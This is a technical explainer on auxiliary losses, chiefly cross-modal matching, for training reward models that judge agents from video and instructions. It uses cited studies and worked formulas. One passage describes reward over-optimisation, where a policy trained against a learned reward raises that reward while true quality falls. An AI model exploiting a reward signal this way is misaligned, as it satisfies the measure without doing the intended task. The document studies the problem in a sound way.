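# Auxiliary losses for training reward models from language and vision

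## What the reward labels teach, and why a second loss is added

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements which behaviour people prefer, then scores behaviour accordingly. Developers build one when nobody can write the score as a program. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of the request "set a cup down near you". People word it in many ways, an agent can satisfy it in many ways, the colour of the cup is irrelevant, and "near" has no agreed limit. So developers collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train another network, the policy, to choose actions that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

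A reward model that judges images or video against a written instruction often learns too little from human judgements alone. Developers therefore train the same network on additional objectives, such as deciding whether a video and an instruction match or predicting what a human demonstrator did next. Such an objective is called an auxiliary loss. Developers add it to improve the part of the network that processes images and text, and its output is normally unused once the model starts giving rewards.

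### From a human judgement to a number

The Interactive Agents Team's agents act in a simulated 3D house, where a person types instructions or questions and the agent moves about, handles objects and answers. The reward model receives images from the agent's viewpoint and the dialogue. A ResNet, a standard image network, processes each frame, and an embedding layer turns the words into vectors. A Transformer combines the two, and an LSTM, a recurrent network, carries information forward from earlier frames. These parts form the encoder. The reward head, a small network with a single output, sits on top of the encoder and estimates how well the agent is doing at time $t$.

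The policy's reward is the change in that estimate from one step to the next. In one recorded episode, a person asked for a row of yellow fruits. The reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one.

More recent reward models usually start from a vision-language model (a network pretrained on images and text together) instead of an encoder assembled for the purpose. For example, *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the word-prediction layer of an 8-billion-parameter model with a linear layer that outputs one number.

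The labels that train the reward head are mostly comparisons. A person sees two items and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry loss turns that choice into a training signal. If the model gives the preferred item the score $r_w$ and the other item the score $r_l$, it implies a probability that people prefer the first, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}, \qquad L_R = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

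Suppose the preferred video scores 1.0 and the other 0.2. The difference is 0.8, the implied probability is 0.690, and the loss is 0.371. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.171, and if they were equal, it would be 0.693. The gradient is $-(1 - 0.690) = -0.310$ with respect to the preferred score and $+0.310$ with respect to the other, so a training step raises the preferred score and lowers the other. The gradient shrinks as the implied probability approaches 1, and at a difference of 4 its magnitude is only 0.018.

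For video, the Interactive Agents Team took both items in a pair from the same episode, because two open-ended interactions with different rooms and tasks are hard to compare. Annotators watched recordings and marked moments where the agent made progress (positive) or slipped back (negative). The team treated a positive mark between two time points as a preference for the later one and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. They left out pairs of time points with both kinds of mark between them.

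This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it. Each comparison supplies at most one bit of information and does not show why the winner was preferred. Any feature of the pixels or words that separates winners from losers in the training data will therefore lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the cup.

### How a second loss reaches the encoder

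Write $\theta$ for the weights of the encoder, $\varphi_R$ for those of the reward head, and $\varphi_i$ for those of the head that serves auxiliary loss $i$. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_R(\theta, \varphi_R) + \sum_i \lambda_i \, L_i(\theta, \varphi_i)$$

where the developer chooses each weight $\lambda_i$. In a training step the encoder turns a batch of images and text into vectors, the heads turn those vectors into predictions, and each prediction yields a loss. Backpropagation then runs the other way. A head's weights occur in only one term of the sum, so they respond only to their own loss. The encoder's weights occur in every term, and their gradient is a sum:

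$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{total}} = \nabla_\theta L_R + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_\theta L_i$$

The losses do not have to use the same data. An unrated recording can still help train the encoder that the reward head relies on, through an auxiliary loss.

Whether the contribution helps depends on direction. Call the reward gradient $g_R$ and the gradient of a single auxiliary loss $g_A$. A small step of size $\eta$ down the total loss changes the reward loss by about

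$$\Delta L_R \approx -\eta \left( \lVert g_R \rVert^2 + \lambda \, g_R \cdot g_A \right)$$

The auxiliary loss speeds up learning of the reward when the two gradients point roughly the same way and slows it when they conflict. With $\lVert g_R \rVert^2 = 1$ and $g_R \cdot g_A = -0.5$, an auxiliary weight of 1 halves the progress on the reward loss and a weight of 3 reverses it. This covers only the fit to the training labels. An auxiliary loss that slows that fit can still improve scores on new behaviour, which is usually the reason for adding it.

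A loss is called auxiliary because of its role in training, whatever its form. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot reward model on the unweighted sum of a progress loss, a success loss and a preference loss, with separate heads on one pretrained vision-language model. The robot's reward comes from the progress head, so the preference loss, which compares two videos, is the auxiliary objective.

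The idea comes from training policies. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Jaderberg and colleagues' 2016 work on unsupervised auxiliary tasks and CURL, a contrastive method from 2020, as early examples. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, 2020) applied the idea both to a policy and to a separate network whose score served as the policy's reward.

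### Three uses of the word "contrastive"

Many auxiliary losses are contrastive, but the term is confusing because the literature also uses it for two things that are not auxiliary losses.

A contrastive auxiliary loss trains the network to distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones. A video is matched when paired with its own instruction and mismatched when paired with an instruction from another episode. The network's prediction of whether a pair matches is not used to compute the reward, so the auxiliary loss affects the reward only by changing the encoder.

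A contrastive similarity can also be the reward. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and one for text, and contrastive training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together. A developer can encode the current camera image as $v_t$ and the written goal as $w$, and pay the policy their cosine similarity:

$$r_t = \frac{v_t \cdot w}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

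This set-up has no reward head and needs no human comparisons. The contrastive loss produces the reward directly. Koussios and colleagues work with rewards of this kind. Their added losses change the similarity score itself, so their results apply only by analogy to a model with a separate reward head.

Finally, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "contrastive rewards" to mean rewards with a baseline subtracted. Before reinforcement learning starts, the method samples several answers to each prompt from the language model fine-tuned on example answers, and scores them with the finished reward model. During reinforcement learning, it subtracts the mean of those scores from the score of each new answer. If the baseline answers score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a new answer with a score of 1.0 earns a reward of 0.6. The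 reward model, including its encoder, is not trained further.

### Where the labels fall short

A table in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the reward as "Dense" in ordinary Atari games, "Sparse" in board games, and "Noisy Sparse" in learning from human feedback. For video, the reward is even noisier and sparser.

The Interactive Agents Team collected 5,104,000 marks, each a plus or a minus, over 364,690 five-minute episodes, or some 30,000 hours of recordings. That is about 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds. The encoder would have to learn from these marks what a tissue roll looks like, what "bathtub" refers to and what counts as putting one in the other. The recordings contain far more possible training targets. The 2020 DeepMind group's agents chose 15 actions per second, and at that rate five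 minutes of human play contain 4,500 actions to predict, though in most of those steps the human did nothing.

In experiments with text, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance, whatever the size of the network. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not. The labels came from another model and had no random error, so noise cannot explain the threshold. An auxiliary loss can give the encoder information from a source other than the comparisons. *GRAM* (2025) does this for text by training the reward model to generate responses on unlabelled data before training it on preference labels. The model thereby acquires features that the later comparisons can use.

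An auxiliary loss that fits the task can replace many binary comparisons. Koussios and colleagues counted how many comparisons an otherwise identical model needed to match one fine-tuned with auxiliary losses alone. The number ranged from about 670 for a toy problem, driving a car out of a valley, to about 13,500 for a simulated robot arm reaching a target. However, they had first trained the model on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. They also chose the loss for each environment by hand, using known symmetries or geometry of the task.

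Reward labels are also noisy, because people misclick, disagree about what "near" means, or judge a hard case carelessly. Several ratings of the same episode would average some of this out, but the Interactive Agents Team had 1.2 raters per episode on average, so most marks are one person's opinion. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models such errors in a common way, dividing the true difference in quality by a noise scale $\beta$ before applying the logistic function. For a true difference of 0.8, people pick the worse item 31% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 40% of the time when $\beta = 2$. The Bradley-Terry loss then trains the encoder to fit these random errors too. Many auxiliary targets avoid rater error because they come from the recording, such as which instruction went with which video or which frame came later, but they can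 be wrong in other ways, as when a "mismatched" instruction happens to fit the video.

Irrelevant cues would remain a problem even with perfect labels. The 2020 DeepMind group encountered this with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish human behaviour from the agent's. Its score serves as the reward. The discriminator's input is a short film with words, which contains many accidental details. The group warned that the network could memorise the shade of pink in one patch of pixels from a human demonstration and ignore what the people were doing. A policy trained on that score would not earn more reward for behaving more like a person. Part of the group's remedy was a cross-modal matching loss, which trains the network to predict whether the images and the instruction come from the same episode. The shade of one patch helps little with that prediction, so the encoder has to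 represent something about objects and words.

Li and colleagues measured a related failure in reward models that score written answers to questions about images. They trained models on each of three preference datasets and tested them on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on test data from the same source as the training data and 68.1% on data from the other sources. The models were largely ignoring the images. Removing them in training, in testing or in both lowered same-source accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In one of the datasets, the rejected answers are good answers with false details written into them, and the edits leave traces in the wording. A model trained on it scored 100% on its own test set and as low as 47.8%, which is below chance, on the others. Answer length explains only a little of this, since text-only models kept most of their accuracy on length-balanced pairs.

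These results show that the reward loss does not force a model to use the image when the text alone is enough to predict the answer. They do not show that an auxiliary loss is the solution. Li and colleagues raised average accuracy on other sources from 68.1% to 78.5% without one, by giving more weight to training examples that a text-only model got wrong.

The last difficulty is that a reward model is used under conditions its labels do not cover. A policy in training explores, makes mistakes that lead to further mistakes, and ends up in situations no annotator has seen. Liang and colleagues say that robot reward models need examples of failure for this reason. The Interactive Agents Team called its learned reward local because it gives useful judgements only near the current policy, so people have to supply more annotation as the policy changes.

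How a network responds to an unfamiliar scene depends on which familiar scenes its encoder represents similarly. The 2020 DeepMind group used this to justify auxiliary losses, which change how the network generalises by making some pairs of observations harder for the later layers to tell apart and other pairs easier. The group first made this argument for policies, then extended it to the discriminator.

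All four weaknesses do more damage once a policy trains against the reward model, because training favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. At first, a higher learned reward usually means better behaviour. Over-optimisation begins when raising the learned reward further lowers true quality. Experimenters can find this point only if they have a trusted measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and never trained the policy on its score, which they called the gold reward. The gold reward rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. A reward model can therefore do very well on a fixed test set and still fail when a policy trains against it.

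### The case for leaving it out

The simplest alternative to an auxiliary loss is to collect more and better labels. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave both higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. In robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned on a large, varied set of progress scores from 1 to 5. Its average error of 0.665 points was the lowest of 22 models, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.902. But its error was 1.394 on one two-armed robot dataset, and it ranked eighth on a different dataset.

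Labels do run into diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of reward learning, that $M$ comparisons can support an improvement of at most

$$s\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$$

where $s$ is the spread of true quality among possible responses and $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 0.5$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by 22%. In experiments on text with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm growth fitted well, with and without label noise. The proof assumes that the quality of one response says nothing about the quality of another, which leaves out the very thing a good encoder provides. So it shows that labels become a costly way to improve, without showing that an auxiliary loss would do better.

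A stronger pretrained encoder is the more serious alternative. A model trained on millions of captioned images can already recognize a cup. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes a family of methods that start from such a model and fine-tune it to judge progress, rather than relying on general visual training to capture progress.

Liang and colleagues measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding the preference loss raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the training data raised it to 0.64. When the researchers replaced the pretrained model with a smaller network of a different design, the score fell to 0.01, even with the preference loss. The replacement had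 500 million parameters against about 4 billion, so size accounts for some unknown part of the drop. Still, the preference loss helped substantially only with a strong encoder. On a simulated benchmark, adding the preference loss also improved the ranking of attempts, but it lowered the correlation between reward and elapsed time in successful attempts from 0.96 to 0.90.

Extra loss terms can also make a reward model worse. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) trained the same pretrained model on the same robot demonstrations with several published objectives, then tested how often each version picked the better of two moments in tasks it had not seen. One objective that relates images to text scored 58.1%. Adding a second term, based on the order of the images, lowered the score to 56.1%. Adding a third, which matches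 images with captions, produced the full published method, LIV, which scored 52.1%, close to guessing. A simple triplet loss, which only trains the model to place later frames closer to the instruction than earlier ones, scored 68.9%. Roy and colleagues suggest that much of the progress credited to elaborate objectives may come from differences in data and architecture. Their study is small, with 132 demonstrations and three test tasks, and LIV trained unstably. It also used similarity directly as the reward, so every term affected the score itself. A separate reward head could in principle learn to ignore whatever an auxiliary loss adds to the encoder.

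That protection is incomplete, because the auxiliary gradients still change the vectors that the reward head takes as input. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) avoids this risk in one version of its text reward model, in which a reward head and a text-generation head share an encoder. It sets the gradients from the text loss to zero before they reach the encoder. The text loss then cannot disturb the reward model, but the encoder also learns nothing from that loss.

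An auxiliary loss also cannot supply an understanding that the encoder lacks altogether. Koussios and colleagues repeated their experiment with starting models of varying quality. Models of middling quality failed at the task on their own but succeeded with the added losses. Weaker models failed even with the losses, because the losses can make a reward more consistent but contain no information about what the goal looks like.

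## Matching images to instructions

To detect whether an agent has put the duck on the bed, a reward model needs an encoder that can recognize ducks and beds. Recordings of people following instructions contain much of the information needed to learn this, because a person told to fetch a duck usually ends up looking at one. A cross-modal matching loss uses this information by training the network to classify whether a recording and an instruction belong together.

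### The procedure

One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of $B$ recordings, each with its own instruction. Call the images of recording $n$ $v_n$ and its instruction $w_n$.
2. Pass each true pair $(v_n, w_n)$ through the encoder. A small classifier head turns the result into $D(v_n, w_n)$, the estimated probability that the two belong together.
3. Shift the instructions by one place, so that recording 1 gets instruction 2, recording 2 gets instruction 3, and the last recording gets instruction 1. Pass these mismatched pairs through the same encoder and head.
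4. Compute the loss, with a target of 1 for true pairs and 0 for mismatched ones, and backpropagate it through the head into the encoder.

For a single moment in each recording, the loss is

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\Big[\ln D(v_n, w_n) + \ln\big(1 - D(v_n, w_{n+1})\big)\Big], \qquad w_{B+1} = w_1$$

Here is a batch of three, with invented probabilities:

| Recording | $D$ with its own instruction | $D$ with the next instruction | Contribution |
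|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "lift a red robot" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.580 |
| 2: "put the duck on the bed" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.204 |
| 3: "put three balls in a row" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.329 |

The contributions average 0.704, compared with a loss of $2\ln 2 = 1.386$ for a head that always outputs 0.5. Recording 2 contributes the most and produces the largest gradients, so this step mainly improves the network's handling of ducks, beds and balls.

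*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) and its successor, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021), both used this formula, summed over the time steps of each recording. The second paper introduced an agent called MIA. An instruction stays in MIA's input until the person types a new one, so every frame after the first instruction has a target for the matching loss. Imitating typed words provides far fewer targets, since only about one time step in 2,000 in the 2020 recordings contained a message for the agent to imitate.

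Because the instructions are shifted, every instruction and every recording in the batch occurs once in a true pair and once in a mismatched pair. So a network that uses only the words, or only the images, cannot get the loss below 1.386 except by luck or by memorising the batch. Li and colleagues' reward models, described earlier, could score answers well while ignoring the images. The matching loss prevents this, at least for its own prediction.

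The lowest possible loss belongs to a classifier that outputs

$$D^*(v, w) = \frac{p(w \mid v)}{p(w \mid v) + p(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ is how often the instruction occurs overall and $p(w \mid v)$ is how often it occurs with these images. If an instruction is nine times as common with these images as it is in general, the output is 0.9. If the camera is facing a blank wall, the images say nothing about the instruction and the output is 0.5. The classifier thus measures association. Whether anyone carried out the instruction enters only indirectly, through what tends to be on screen when people carry it out.

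### Where the loss attaches

In MIA the classifier is a separate head on the part of the encoder that combines image and words. This part is below the LSTM that serves as memory, so the matching gradient trains the perceptual layers but not the memory. The matched pairs come from the batch the agent already uses to imitate people. The mismatched pairs need one more pass through the perceptual layers, which slows training by less than 1%.

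MIA is a policy, but *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applied the same loss to the 2022 reward model. There, the separate head partly protects the reward from wrong matching labels.

The loss can also act on the reward output directly. The 2020 DeepMind group did this with what it called an evaluation model, a network that watches a whole episode and estimates the probability $r(v, w)$ that the agent succeeded. In the matching loss, $r$ simply takes the place of $D$:

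$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\Big[\ln r(v_n, w_n) + \ln\big(1 - r(v_n, w_{n+1})\big)\Big]$$

Each mismatched pair now trains the success estimate itself to be low when the video shows a different task. For one family of evaluation models, the group treated the choice between the two designs, a shared head or a separate one, as a setting to tune.

A developer can also add the mismatched pairs to the reward model's training data without changing the loss function. The 2022 team did this alongside its matching loss. For each episode, with probability 0.33, it created an artificial example of bad behaviour by replacing either the person's instruction or the agent's utterance with another from the batch. Over 364,690 episodes, that comes to about 120,000 artificial examples. Strictly speaking, this is data augmentation, since the examples train the reward head through the reward loss. Unlike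 the matching loss, it gives the model practice at judging replies. For example, an agent that answers "three beds" to a question about a ball has clearly failed, but annotators may rarely have seen such a failure.

The drawback is that a wrong label now trains the reward directly. The 2022 paper reports that the reward model benefited from its matching and imitation losses, but it gives no figure for either and does not test the swapped examples separately, so the size of the method's benefit is unknown.

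### A reward model trained with and without it

The best direct evidence on reward accuracy comes from the 2020 evaluation model, which the DeepMind group trained to predict whether human raters had marked an episode as a success. It used only episodes in which one person gave an instruction and another carried it out. The model received the instruction and 32 frames, evenly spaced from the moment of the instruction to the end of the episode. A ResNet processed the frames, and a Transformer combined them with the words.

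Of the human episodes, 93.27% were successes, so a model that always predicted success would have that same accuracy but be useless. The group therefore filled each training batch with equal numbers of successes and failures. It also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, which is 50% for a model that always predicts success.

The matching loss used only the successful episodes, which made up half of each batch. The group swapped the instructions for half of those episodes and trained the model to tell which videos had swapped instructions.

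The group chose between models using a validation score that gave half the weight to balanced accuracy on human episodes and a quarter each to balanced accuracy on a weak agent and a strong one. The best model scored 76.08%. The group called the matching loss "crucial for best performance" and credited it with an improvement of 3.38%. Without the loss, the model would have scored about 72.7% if that figure means percentage points, or about 73.6% if it means a relative gain.

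This gain in reward accuracy is real but modest, and there are reasons to be careful with it. The score combines judgements of people and agents, so it does not show whether the loss improved judgements of agents, which are the ones a reward model needs to make. The group also used the same score to choose the settings, the success threshold and when to stop training. For the Transformer model, it tried matching weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 with four learning rates, which gave eight configurations with the loss and four without, and so more chances of a high score with the loss. The appendix lists two models trained on matching alone, with no success labels, but the text does not discuss their results.

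The finished model had a balanced accuracy of 82.17% on human episodes and 62.47% on episodes from the group's best agent. Additional human ratings averaged 90.24% across both. The model's score on agent episodes is closer to chance (50%) than to the human ratings. A model that recognised 80% of the successes and 45% of the failures would get about the same score.

The same model did much better when its judgements were averaged over many episodes. Its predicted success rates for different agents closely tracked those from human raters, with an $R^2$ of 0.923. This made it good enough for comparing agents, as the group did, even though it often misjudged individual attempts. The group did not train a policy on the model. Such a policy would receive the individual judgements, including any mistakes the model makes consistently.

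Part of the drop from people to agents comes from when success occurs in the video. In the human recordings, the person giving the instruction usually ended the episode soon after it succeeded, so success came near the end. Agent episodes always ran for two minutes, so success came earlier and other things happened afterwards. To address this, the group tried a further auxiliary loss, which trained a separate head to predict the frame in which the task was completed. With this loss, a ResNet that shares information between neighbouring frames reached 75.84%, almost as good as the Transformer model. The group did not combine this approach with the Transformer.

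An early version for question answering, which also used the matching loss, did worse. It ranked the agents almost correctly but had much lower balanced accuracy and predicted success too often. The group suspected that the human training data contained too few wrong answers.

In the small robotics study by Roy and colleagues described earlier, however, a term that matches images with captions made the reward less accurate, though in that study the term acted directly on the reward.

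### The adversarial discriminator

The 2020 DeepMind group also applied the matching loss to its discriminator, the network described earlier whose score rewards the policy for behaving like a person. This method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), needs no ratings. It turns the discriminator's estimate $D_{\text{human}}$, the probability that a stretch of behaviour came from a person, into the reward

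$$r_t = -\ln(1 - D_{\text{human}})$$

The reward is 0.69 at $D_{\text{human}} = 0.5$ and 2.30 at $D_{\text{human}} = 0.9$. The discriminator and the agent train in turns, with the discriminator getting better at detecting the agent and the agent getting harder to detect.

The discriminator received about one second of video at a time, along with the instruction. The matching head took each frame's combined image-and-text vector as input, before a second Transformer compared frames over time. The group computed the matching loss on human recordings only. It scaled the adversarial loss down to a hundredth and relied mostly on the matching loss to train the encoder. It also randomly rotated, sheared, shifted and cropped the images so that the discriminator could not depend on exact pixels.

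The group tested the combination on the simple task of putting a named object on the bed. The training data were 40,498 successful human episodes. A program checked which object ended up on the bed, but no agent trained on its results.

| Imitation of human actions | GAIL reward | Auxiliary losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | No improvement on an untrained agent |
| Yes | No | No | Put objects on the bed, apparently at random |
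| Yes | Yes | No | Reasonable |
| Yes | No | Yes | As good as the row above, or better |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Best |

The agent in the last row differs from the one in the third row in several ways, so the last row's result doesn't prove that the matching loss makes a better reward. That agent's policy had a matching loss and another loss about which objects were in view, and its discriminator had a matching loss and the altered images. In the fourth row, the policy's own losses were enough for a large improvement without any learned reward. The group never ran an agent with auxiliary losses on the discriminator alone, or on the policy alone while GAIL was in use, so the share of the improvement due to matching in the discriminator could be large or close to zero.

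One informal observation supports the matching loss. The group noticed that when the discriminator began to give low scores to human recordings it had not trained on, the agent usually went on to behave badly. Overfitting in the discriminator is therefore a real problem, and a matching loss might reduce it.

### Gains in policies

Most of the measured gains from matching are in policies. These gains are often large, but they are not evidence about reward models.

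In the 2020 work, human raters judged that an agent trained only to imitate people succeeded in 20.12% of episodes, compared with 37.28% when auxiliary losses were added. One of these losses concerned the objects in view and used information from inside the simulator, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from matching images to instructions.

MIA provides a cleaner test because matching was its only auxiliary loss. The 2021 team had dropped everything that depended on the simulator's internal information. Removing the matching loss clearly lowered the agent's performance with human judges and on automatic tests. It also shrank the network from 57 to 56 million parameters, a difference too small to explain much of the drop.

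In the same experiments, MIA's matching loss on held-out recordings began to rise while training continued, a sign that the network was memorising which instruction went with which recording. Yet agents saved at the point of lowest total validation loss always performed worse with human judges than agents trained for longer. A rising validation loss was therefore a poor reason to stop training the policy. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a reward model, which is used only for its judgements.

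*CAREL* (Saghafian, Izadi and colleagues, 2024) tested a different form of matching in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Its loss compares each episode with every instruction in the batch and trains the network to give the correct instruction the highest similarity. The similarity combines four comparisons, pairing both the whole episode and its individual observations with both the whole instruction and its individual words.

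They measured success on unseen tasks partway through training. For going to several objects in sequence, success after 10 million steps was 41% without the loss and 73% with it. For opening doors in a given order, it was 24% without the loss and 79% with it after 3 million steps. On the hardest set of tasks, the figures were 20% and 28% after 20 million steps. Some of the advantage on the door task lasted. Agents trained with the loss had reached 97% success when they converged, compared with 62% for the original method after the same amount of training. These results come from two random seeds. The loss also slowed training from an average of 669 frames per second to 420.

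A policy and a reward model both have to recognise the red ball, so some of this benefit should carry over. But the policy can act on a rough idea of what the instruction refers to and learn the rest from imitation or a reward, while the reward model has to tell an attempt that worked from one that nearly worked. The gains were 17 percentage points of human-judged success for the policy and about 3 points of validation score for the evaluation model. This is only a hint that matching helps policies more than reward models, because the scales are not comparable.

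### When the wrong instruction fits

A shifted instruction sometimes still describes the video. If recording 1 shows someone lifting a red robot and recording 2 came with the instruction "pick up a toy", pairing the first video with the second instruction creates a false negative, because the pair has a target of 0 even though the instruction fits.

Suppose that true pairs always fit and that a shifted instruction fits with probability $q$. For every fitting pair with a target of 1, there are then $q$ fitting pairs with a target of 0. The best the classifier can do with a fitting pair is to output the share of such pairs that are true ones:

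$$D^* = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

At $q = 0.1$ this is 0.91. For a pair that does not fit, the best output is still 0. The loss also has a floor that no amount of training can remove:

$$L_{\min} = \ln(1+q) + q\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

When $q = 0.1$, the lowest possible loss is 0.335, so a loss that levels off there is not evidence that the encoder has stopped learning too early.

This does little damage with a separate head, because fitting pairs still score far above the others and the encoder still has to represent what distinguishes them. It matters more when the output is also the reward, because $q$ depends on the instruction. A vague request such as "lift something" might fit half of all recordings, which gives a best output of 0.67. A request to put a purple rocket under the piano fits almost none, so its best output is close to 1. Two equally successful attempts would then get different rewards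 because one request was vaguer. Real success labels, such as those the evaluation model also trained on, partly offset this effect.

The 2022 team created roughly 120,000 artificial failures for its reward data by swapping instructions. If a tenth of the swapped instructions still fitted the behaviour, about 12,000 examples would teach the model to penalise correct behaviour. The team wrote that swapping an instruction "almost always" made the behaviour inconsistent with it, but reported no count. The claim is believable for instructions, since those in MIA's dataset averaged about eight words and there were 778,808 different ones.

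In the same dataset, however, the replies of the person carrying out the instructions averaged two words, and at least three quarters of them had no more than two. Because a short reply such as "yes" correctly answers many questions, a shuffled reply is much more likely than a shuffled instruction to be a false negative. Anyone who uses both kinds of swap would do well to check a few hundred of each by hand.

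Comparing each recording with the whole batch, as Saghafian and colleagues do, makes false negatives more frequent. With 32 recordings in a batch and $q = 0.1$, about three of the other recordings' instructions also fit each recording. Even a perfect network could then give the true instruction an average probability of only 0.30. But the extra comparisons also provide more information per step, so using the whole batch is a trade-off.

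### Easy negatives and object names

Most shifted pairs are too different from the true ones, unlike false negatives, which are too similar. If the video shows a duck on a bed and the shifted instruction is about three balls, the network can reject the pair by detecting that there are no balls. It does not need to learn what "on" means, or to detect whether the duck arrived on the bed or was there from the start.

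Suppose that 2% of shifted instructions name objects that are in view. The formula for the floor then gives a minimum loss of 0.098 for a network that checks only whether the named objects are in view. Guessing gives 1.386, so recognising objects by name removes 93% of the loss. A network has to learn everything else in the instruction (verbs, positions, numbers, order) from the remaining 7%.

The automatic tests in the 2020 work are consistent with this. Adding the auxiliary losses to the imitation agent raised its score for lifting a named object from 0.13 to 0.55, and for naming an object's colour from 0.18 to 0.43. Its score for placing one object near another rose only from 0.14 to 0.19, and for counting from 0.27 to 0.34. These tests cannot isolate the effect of the matching loss, because the loss about objects in view trains the knowledge of names and colours that improved most. Placing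 an object is also physically harder than lifting one, which could partly explain its smaller gain.

The 2020 DeepMind group found that matching did not teach its agents to recognise distant objects in crowded scenes. People carrying out an instruction walk up to the object, so the recordings pair its name with close views. The group therefore added the loss about objects in view. At each step it gave the network a colour and an object, such as "yellow duck", and trained it to predict whether that combination was visible. Half of the combinations were visible. The simulator supplied the answers, but the group thought ordinary human labelling of images would work as well.

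Yan, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, widened the vocabulary by replacing the instruction with a caption. They collected captions for 78,000 images from the same simulated house, trained a captioning model on these and a much larger set of uncaptioned images, and used it to caption what the agent saw during training. The agent then learned both to produce these captions and to distinguish the caption of its current view from that of another recording, using the same shift by one place. A caption describes the frame it belongs to, unlike an instruction, which may refer to something not yet in view.

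To test this, they removed every instruction about drums from the agent's training data. With a captioning model whose training data included 585 captions mentioning drums, the agent reached about 70% of the performance of one trained on 9,344 additional episodes of instructions about drums. This result reflects the combined effect of the two caption losses, and it again concerns a policy. For a reward model, it suggests that a small number of captions could cover objects that appear in the recordings but not in the instructions.

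The network needs harder mismatched pairs to learn more than names. A developer can take the wrong instruction from a recording made in the same room or involving the same objects, so that the network has to distinguish "put the duck on the bed" from "put the duck under the bed". If such pairs make up half of the mismatches in the example above, the network that checks only names cannot get its loss below 0.97, and most of the loss then depends on understanding the rest of the sentence.

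Another way is to edit the instruction by changing one colour, number or preposition. Editing gives precise control but can bring back the shortcut that shifting removes. If edited sentences read slightly differently from real ones, the network can identify them without using the video, as happened with the edited answers in Li and colleagues' data. A sensible precaution is to use an edited instruction only if it is also the true instruction for another recording.

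Harder pairs are also more likely to be false negatives. For example, "put the duck beside the bed" and "put the duck near the bed" differ by one word, and the same video can satisfy both.

### A match is not a success

Suppose an agent is told to "take the white robot and place it on the bed". It finds the robot, carries it across the room and drops it on the floor beside the bed. Although the attempt failed, the video shows the robot, the bed and the right sort of movement, so it matches this instruction far better than it matches one about counting chairs.

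This causes trouble during training as well as afterwards. If the batch contains failed attempts, each of them enters the matching loss with its own instruction and a target of 1. Let $s$ be the fraction of recordings in which the agent or person did what the instruction said, and let $q$ again be the chance that a shifted instruction fits. A classifier that could see only whether the video satisfies the instruction would do best to output

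$$\frac{s}{s+q} \quad \text{for a success}, \qquad \frac{1-s}{(1-s)+(1-q)} \quad \text{for a failure}$$

With human recordings, where $s$ is about 0.93, and with $q = 0.1$, these are 0.90 and 0.07. With an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time, they are 0.67 and 0.47, so most of the distinction is lost. The calculation also overstates how well the method works, because a real network can detect that the failed attempt involved the right robot and that the shifted instruction is unrelated to the attempt, so it will learn to score the failure as a match.

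For this reason, some methods apply the loss only to successes. The 2020 evaluation model had to do this, because the same failed episode would otherwise have had a target of 0 in the success loss and 1 in the matching loss. The discriminator used only human recordings, most of which were successful anyway. Saghafian and colleagues count an episode as successful if its total reward exceeds a set fraction of the maximum. They leave the other episodes out of the matching loss but still use them for reinforcement learning.

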